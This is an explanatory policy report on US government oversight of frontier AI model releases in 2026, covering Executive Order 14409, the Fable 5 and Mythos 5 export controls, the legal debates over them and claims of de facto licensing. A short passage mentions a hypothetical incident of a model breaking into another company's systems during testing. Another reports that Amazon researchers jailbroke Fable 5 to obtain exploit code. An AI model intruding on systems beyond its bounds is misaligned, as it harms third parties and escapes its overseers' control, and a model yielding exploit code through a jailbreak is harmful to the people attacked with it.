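Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed The Information's report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

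Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal gives them some reason to worry, since it suggests that the White House was willing to overrule a choice of director because of his former employer. Supporters of the change reply that CAISI will have more influence, and perhaps more money, if it is closer to the president. Influence matters because evaluations are of little use if the people deciding on a release don't read them.

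In November the arrangement was too new to show either effect. But interference is harder to detect now that scores are no longer published, because outside researchers can't compare a private briefing with their own results. They would not know if an official had softened a warning.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to design the new process. It put the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. CISA helps protect civilian government networks and essential services. The Commerce Department, through NIST, has only a consulting role. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal report, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

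The three bodies must first develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The Federal Register text mentions only cyber capabilities in this test, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements.

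Keeping the criteria secret stops developers from training a model to score just below the threshold and prevents hostile governments from learning what the NSA considers dangerous. But the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can comment on federal standards. Foreign governments may also object to their countries' developers handing models to an American intelligence agency.

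The order then describes a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the company releases the model to partners, which may be before the public release. Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. Government testers could have it from 1 September. From October, the banks and power companies would use it to find and fix flaws in their systems, and the public might get it in November. The order doesn't limit the time between the partner release and the public release, so the public could wait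 much longer than 30 days.

Before the order, Anthropic had chosen its own Glasswing partners. Joint selection gives officials a say in which companies get a head start. Officials may know better than a developer which water systems or banks are most exposed, but they may also favour certain companies. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that such moves could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

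The end of Section 3 states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model, so an agency can't cite it as authority to block a release. But agencies keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls, so the clause doesn't settle how free a company is to decline. The order also doesn't give companies rights they can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order, though it might have a claim under a contract or another law.

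The version that Trump declined to sign in May would have allowed the government 90 days, and an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. The shorter period matters because a lead in AI is brief. Anthropic expected Mythos to have a lead of 6 to 12 months. A 90-day review could have used up a quarter to half of that lead, while a 30-day review would use up a twelfth to a sixth. But a shorter review also gives testers less time to find rare failures, and defenders less time to prepare if the tests reveal a danger.

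### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also deals with the large number of software flaws that models such as Mythos can find. Section 2 told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and Cairncross. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first and help distribute the patches.

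If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both find the same flaw in a small open-source program that hospitals use, and the companies don't coordinate, a volunteer maintainer gets two differently worded reports and has to work out that they describe one problem. A clearinghouse could confirm the flaw once, send a single report and alert the hospitals when a patch is ready. It could also prioritize this flaw over hundreds of trivial ones. But it cannot write and install every patch, so it would not clear the open-source backlog on its own.

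The Next Web reported in early August that the White House had launched the effort under the name Gold Eagle. Little information about its staff or results is public.

Taking part carries risks for a company. Ropes & Gray warns that a court could later order participants to disclose their records of vulnerabilities, and that legal protections cover the sharing of only certain kinds of vulnerability information. A central list of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for foreign hackers.

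Section 2 also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of essential services get better security tools, which can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. Such organisations rarely have the technical staff that the large companies in Glasswing have, so access alone may not help them much.

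### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia.

The public did not get to see the framework. Many observers had expected the government to publish it, because the order classifies the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies outside the meetings did not know the rules. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that no one had said publicly which organisations could become trusted partners, or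 whether foreign governments could be among them.

Most of what is known comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. This coverage is broader than the order's, which is based on a measured level of hacking ability. The classified threshold may be more precise, but only some developers are allowed to see it.

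During the 30 days, the government must store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. Axios reported that "employees" would have limited access to it. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, a company might have to restrict its internal use of a model while officials examine it, which would address a common gap in AI oversight. But the word could refer to government employees, since the order requires rules against leaks by insiders.

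Nolan adds that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible and that people from several agencies would review them. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem. By then, the developer's own staff may also have used the model for months.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. A lobbyist told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was never meant to deal with Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, because it relies on developers wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. The exclusion is harder to justify for American open-weight models. Testing before release is even more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. Some open-weight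 developers dislike the exclusion because customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Officials could largely address both complaints by publishing the rules on confidentiality, access and partner selection, without revealing the classified benchmark.

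CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, although OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review. People familiar with the process told Axios that month that they still did not know how to approach the government, who would examine a model or how to tell whether a model was covered. One described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September also reported that the framework had no public standard for reporting incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems during a test. The White House replied that it was still working with industry on how to implement the framework.

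## Can export controls take a model away from its users?

Executive Order 14409 gave officials no new power to block a release, but it left their powers under other laws intact. Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer that night. Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, after negotiations with the company, and no court decided whether they were legal.

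### The order of 12 June

Export controls traditionally cover goods and technical knowledge that leave the country, such as advanced chips or the designs for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for products with both civilian and military uses. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, which exporters check to see whether they need a licence. But BIS can also privately send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

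Anthropic received its letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, three days after releasing the models. In it, Lutnick required a licence before any export or transfer "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

He cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Reuters' Freifeld reported that Lutnick called this risk unacceptable. The action was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's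 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Lutnick did not need any other department to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau can send an "is informed" letter without their approval (S&P Global, 2026).

### Why Americans lost access too

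The order restricted foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Under the export regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

Suppose a chip company in Seattle shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer working there on a temporary visa. Legally, the company has exported the designs to Canada, even though they never left the office. Showing them to her would not count as an export if she were a permanent resident with a green card.

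A chip company can check the papers of a few engineers, but Anthropic did not know its users' nationalities. An email address and a payment card do not reveal citizenship, and an internet address shows at most where someone is. Blocking all connections from abroad would not have stopped foreign nationals in the United States from using the models. The order also took effect immediately, so the company had no time to build a better check.

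Business customers made the problem harder. A company in Ohio might use sales software that sends requests to Fable 5 on behalf of employees from a dozen countries. Greenberg Traurig warned that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to rely on its customers to check their own employees, contractors and users.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

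Anthropic said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people, too many for individual licences to be a quick solution. It therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter was about foreign intelligence services, but the order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

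David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the government, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

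Kessler told Congress that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reported on 30 June that CAISI researchers had tested both its original and improved safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that summary is accurate, CAISI's findings do little to explain an emergency order.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow because it had unlocked only some of the routine defensive work that Fable 5 refuses as a precaution, not the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart.

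Anthropic also argued that other models could do the same. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter on 14 June. Fortune (2026) reported that other observers thought Anthropic might have been reckless to release Fable 5. Anthropic's comparison covers what Amazon's researchers obtained, so it is weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker might have obtained by developing the method further.

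Anthropic's broadest objection was that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if it applied to every company. That is true if any narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. The government could reply that it acted only because an unusually capable model had a known bypass and, by Sacks's account, the company was unwilling to fix it. Most releases would be allowed under that narrower standard. But the government had not published a standard, so other developers could not tell which one they would face.

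A ban on foreigners also doesn't fit the danger of a jailbreak very well, since an American criminal could use the same method. The jailbreak is an even weaker reason to restrict Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already given to selected users with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes a separate concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This is a better reason to control Mythos as an export, although an order covering only that partner would have been much less disruptive.

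Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack requires and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would give both sides specific criteria to argue about, though it would not settle when a government should intervene.

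### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The models came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls | Lutnick lifts the controls |
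| 1 July | Public access returns | Approved US organisations; talks continue on other partners |

Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first, to a short list of organisations that officials could examine, including major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. In a letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases.

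By 30 June Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Lutnick then conditionally removed the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters' Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

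Anthropic also promised that day to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help them, and supply computing power for government research. The public regained access to Fable 5 after 19 days, but the government gained a continuing role in Anthropic's later releases.

### Is using a model an export?

People use Fable 5 by sending requests over the internet, while the weights stay on the servers. Lutnick's order treated this exchange as an export of the model, contradicting the Commerce Department's earlier guidance. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not hand over technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website.

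In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about it.

The government could argue that giving a foreign developer access to a model amounts to transferring it, because the developer can use distillation to copy some of the model's abilities without the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object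 code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. The user plainly receives the answer, which avoids the question of whether anyone has "released" the model. But this theory would justify controls only on dangerous answers, not on harmless ones such as a summary of a rental contract. To support a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

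Another difficulty is that Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence services in particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied equally to civilians everywhere, including Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

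In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the law's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies before controlling an emerging technology. They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

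### The 2025 rule on model weights

The nearest AI precedent was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It limited exports of advanced chips by country and, for the first time, put the weights of some closed models on the list of controlled items. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which the Trump administration said had "stifled American innovation".

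The rule covered the transfer of model weights, which is much closer to a traditional export because a company that sends weights to a data centre abroad hands over a copy of the model itself. Even if the rule had stayed in force, it would not have affected Fable 5's ordinary users, though it could have affected foreign employees who handled the weights.

The administration cancelled the published rule, but the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for the export regulations, stayed in force. Thirteen months later, the same administration used that law to impose a broader restriction on one company. With a published rule, every developer would have known in advance which models were covered. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could still write one, using a temporary category for new technologies on its control list, once it has decided which technical abilities concern it.

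### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, and the State Department controlled its export.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it online with a paper explaining how it worked. Export rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. The State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper, so he sued.

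A federal judge ruled that Bernstein's source code was speech, which the First Amendment protects. In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less restrictive one. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, two to one, and held the publishing restrictions unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to let a larger panel rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules again before the rehearing, as SAN recounts. The case ended without a final appellate ruling.

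The comparison with Fable 5 is imperfect because Bernstein wanted to publish code that others could read, copy and improve, as the developer of an open-weight model does. Anthropic was selling a service without releasing the model. This difference weakens Anthropic's free-speech claim but makes the export control far more effective, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, while the government could not retrieve copies of an encryption program once someone had posted it online.

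### Are models protected speech?

Bernstein's supporters summed up his case as "code is speech". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented him, now argues that controls on AI models raise the same constitutional problem. A lawyer applying his victory to Fable 5 would have to justify each step in extending it from computer code to a hosted chatbot.

The argument starts from the premise that code can be speech. The Ninth Circuit majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Two other appeals courts agreed that source code has some protection, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). But Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that code is speech only when people use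 it mainly to communicate. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand someone the lock, but that does not make padlocks speech.

The next premise, that a model resembles the code in those cases, is the weakest, because even an expert cannot read billions of weights and understand the ideas in them. Weights tell a machine what to compute, so Rozenshtein compares them to object code, which the Ninth Circuit majority expressly left out of its ruling. Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the resulting weights. A defender of the premise could say that weights are a kind of scientific data, because they are a compressed record of what the model learned from. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use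 weights to run the model, not to study a description of the world.

A lawyer could avoid the problem that people can't read a model's weights by basing the argument on the model's output. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* argues that many chatbot answers easily meet the Supreme Court's test for protected speech, which covers works that communicate ideas. The rights at stake can be the user's rather than the chatbot's. The lawyer Preston Byrne argues that the user is both speaker and listener, because the model produces text only in response to what the user writes. The Supreme Court has protected listeners' rights too, including Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda.

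Mark and Scher accept much of this. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, but they doubt that courts will recognise the model itself as a speaker. Rozenshtein similarly concedes that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is not speech. In 2024 he thought this would matter little, since most people used hosted models and did not need the weights. But the June order cut off hosted models, so his exception applies better to that order than to the controls he was writing about.

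Even if using a model is protected as speech, the government can sometimes restrict it. In *Corley*, the court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could similarly argue that its restriction on a model targets hacking, not ideas. If a court instead found that the restriction targeted the content of the model's answers, it would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn measure. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate AI answers would fail this test.

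National security is a more compelling reason than most, but the June order was not narrow. It cut foreigners off from help with essays and spreadsheets as well as with exploits. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could survive a First Amendment challenge if Congress authorised it and developers had procedural safeguards. But Lutnick gave Anthropic no published criteria and no deadline for a decision.

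An American customer would have a better claim than a foreigner abroad, who generally can't rely on the First Amendment. The government would reply that it had never forbidden Americans to use the models and that Anthropic had cut them off because it could not tell its users apart. A court would then have to decide whether the government was responsible for a cutoff that its order made almost unavoidable.

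A court victory might not lead to wider access. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use a finished model, the government would restrict who could train or run one instead. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, is less worried. Ball prefers to regulate the companies that develop frontier models rather than the models themselves, and he expects that approach to survive strong free-speech protection.

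### The customer lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court, but Anthropic did not. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, had built its platform around Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order applied to them directly. On 23 June the company sued the government in federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

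Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to request a temporary block while the case continued. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the government could impose a similar order on another developer, such as OpenAI.

The company argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency powers over foreign trade. It did not claim a violation of the First Amendment. The exemption reflects free-speech values, but it is statutory, so a court could have applied it without deciding whether models are speech.

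*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls. The court therefore never decided whether using a hosted model is an export. Later that month, Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

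## Is the American review of new models voluntary?

No law requires a developer to show a new model to the government, and the White House says companies decide when to release one. But in June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that developers need the government's consent in practice, though no law requires it. OpenAI and Google have since given officials early access to their strongest models, but officials are not known to have asked any developer to hold back a model since GPT-5.6.

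### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had opposed this kind of control weeks earlier. Altman went to Washington at the beginning of June to argue against requiring developers to get government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He also wanted Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for testing.

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials what the model could do. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy then asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said they did so because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Axios described it as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model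 before its launch.

OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "critical", the highest level of hacking risk on its scale.

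On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 unnamed customers. Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch. He did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reported. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

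Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the 20 customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it gave officials a list. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) said the administration had approved them, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials approved them one at a time. Altman's complaint about the government "picking" customers fits the press accounts better than it fits OpenAI's wording.

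During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman also had what he called a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days later than it had planned.

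A White House official told Axios that no government permission is "required or granted" for a release, and that decisions about its timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Fortune.

OpenAI's explanation in June is better evidence on this question than either side's choice of words. The company said it accepted the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". If it had felt free to ignore the request, it could have made the model broadly available sooner by launching it that day. It evidently expected a refusal to be worse for it than a short delay, although its statement did not mention any threat.

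### Who approves the early users?

In July CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the government was taking over the choice of early users for Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Anthropic's partner list for Glasswing and OpenAI's for Daybreak would need explicit approval through Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reported that companies would need Washington's agreement before bringing partners into any launch.

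An official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. This doesn't quite contradict CNBC's report, because its sources described approval of partners, which officials could require while leaving the public release date to the company. Executive Order 14409 already invited developers and officials to choose partners together, and requiring approval would give the government a veto over that choice.

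David Sacks, who had defended the June order against Anthropic, was now worried about too much control. The Chinese developer Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and argued that other countries would not follow American rules.

Events since July suggest that officials did not take over every partner list. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a set of US organisations only and was coordinating with the government on admitting more, including foreign ones, according to the technology site tbreak. But since October individual researchers have been able to apply for newer Mythos models, and only Anthropic's top tier requires a joint review with the government. Officials may still comment privately on other applicants, but they could hardly examine every researcher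 within Anthropic's two-day target.

### What happened at later launches

The companies have said much more about their own precautions than about the government's reviews.

| Model | Did the government review it? | Delay or limit | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Yes, CAISI tested it | About 20 customers for 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September | Not publicly known | None known; general availability | Not applicable |
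| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Not publicly known | Selected US organisations | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes | Extra safety testing, then a staged release | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in September | Not publicly known | No public release | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Google offered early access | Vetted cybersecurity experts first | Google |
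| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Not publicly known | General availability, with fewer refusals for some vetted users | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Not publicly known | Verified users | Anthropic |

GPT-6 Astra is the most useful comparison with GPT-5.6 because OpenAI rated it as more dangerous. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed it. He told Axios that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

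OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that officials had not identified anything the company needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) warns against treating this as official clearance, since the government had no approval to give or withhold. OpenAI itself had slowed the release to add safety testing. It gave Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to give paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

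There is no sign that officials held back Astra, which suggests that they don't routinely hold back every model with strong hacking abilities. But OpenAI had already decided to keep Astra's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, so officials had less reason to ask for limits. A company that has learned what officials want can make changes before they ask, and outsiders then can't tell whether it acted out of its own caution or to satisfy officials.

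The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more clearly like OpenAI's own choice. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had failed to meet the company's "extremely high bar" for models it gives to users.

Google also described its caution as voluntary. It gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon and began the release with a vetted group of security experts, as Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported. A wider release would follow only after Google finished testing with government agencies and trusted partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. Google thus made government testing a step before the wider release, but that does not mean officials could have prolonged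 the testing or blocked the release.

Less is known about Anthropic's launches. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available from 1 September. According to FedScoop, an Anthropic representative told an audience that the company had "worked very closely with the White House" to release its models quickly. This does not establish whether CAISI or the NSA tested Fable 5.1, but a review is likely because Anthropic promised in June to give government evaluators earlier access to important new models.

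The review is less voluntary for Anthropic than for its competitors. Anthropic promised to coordinate with the government on future models as part of the deal that ended the export controls, and Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments. OpenAI and Google are not known to have made promises under such a threat.

Meta and Google also updated their leading models in the first week of September. It is not publicly known whether the government examined those updates.

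### The argument that review amounts to licensing

Soon after Trump signed the order, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it a "de facto mandatory" licensing requirement. The liberal think tank behind Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the case at length after the summer's events, and Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at the companies' incentives. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

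1. The government sets a secret threshold, so a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching officials.
2. The government helps choose the early users, which makes cooperation commercially valuable.
3. The government has shown that it can shut down a model that is already on the market.
4. A developer that needs to keep launching models therefore has no real option to refuse.

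**The secret threshold.** The order classifies the threshold for covered models, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". But the order sets no penalty for failing to ask whether a model is covered, and the leading developers have a fair idea of which models interest the government because they have Mythos as an example. Secrecy gives a developer a reason to start talking to officials, but it doesn't explain why the developer would have to do what they ask.

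Under the order, a developer and the government can choose early partners together, but this is an optional part of a voluntary scheme. The government's reported role in choosing partners for GPT-5.6 went further, and it began before officials had finished designing the scheme. The evidence of government involvement is weaker for later models. OpenAI gave Astra to its own Daybreak members, Google picked vetted experts for Argon, and there is no public evidence that officials rejected anyone. A developer could also choose its partners without the government, as Anthropic did for Glasswing in April.

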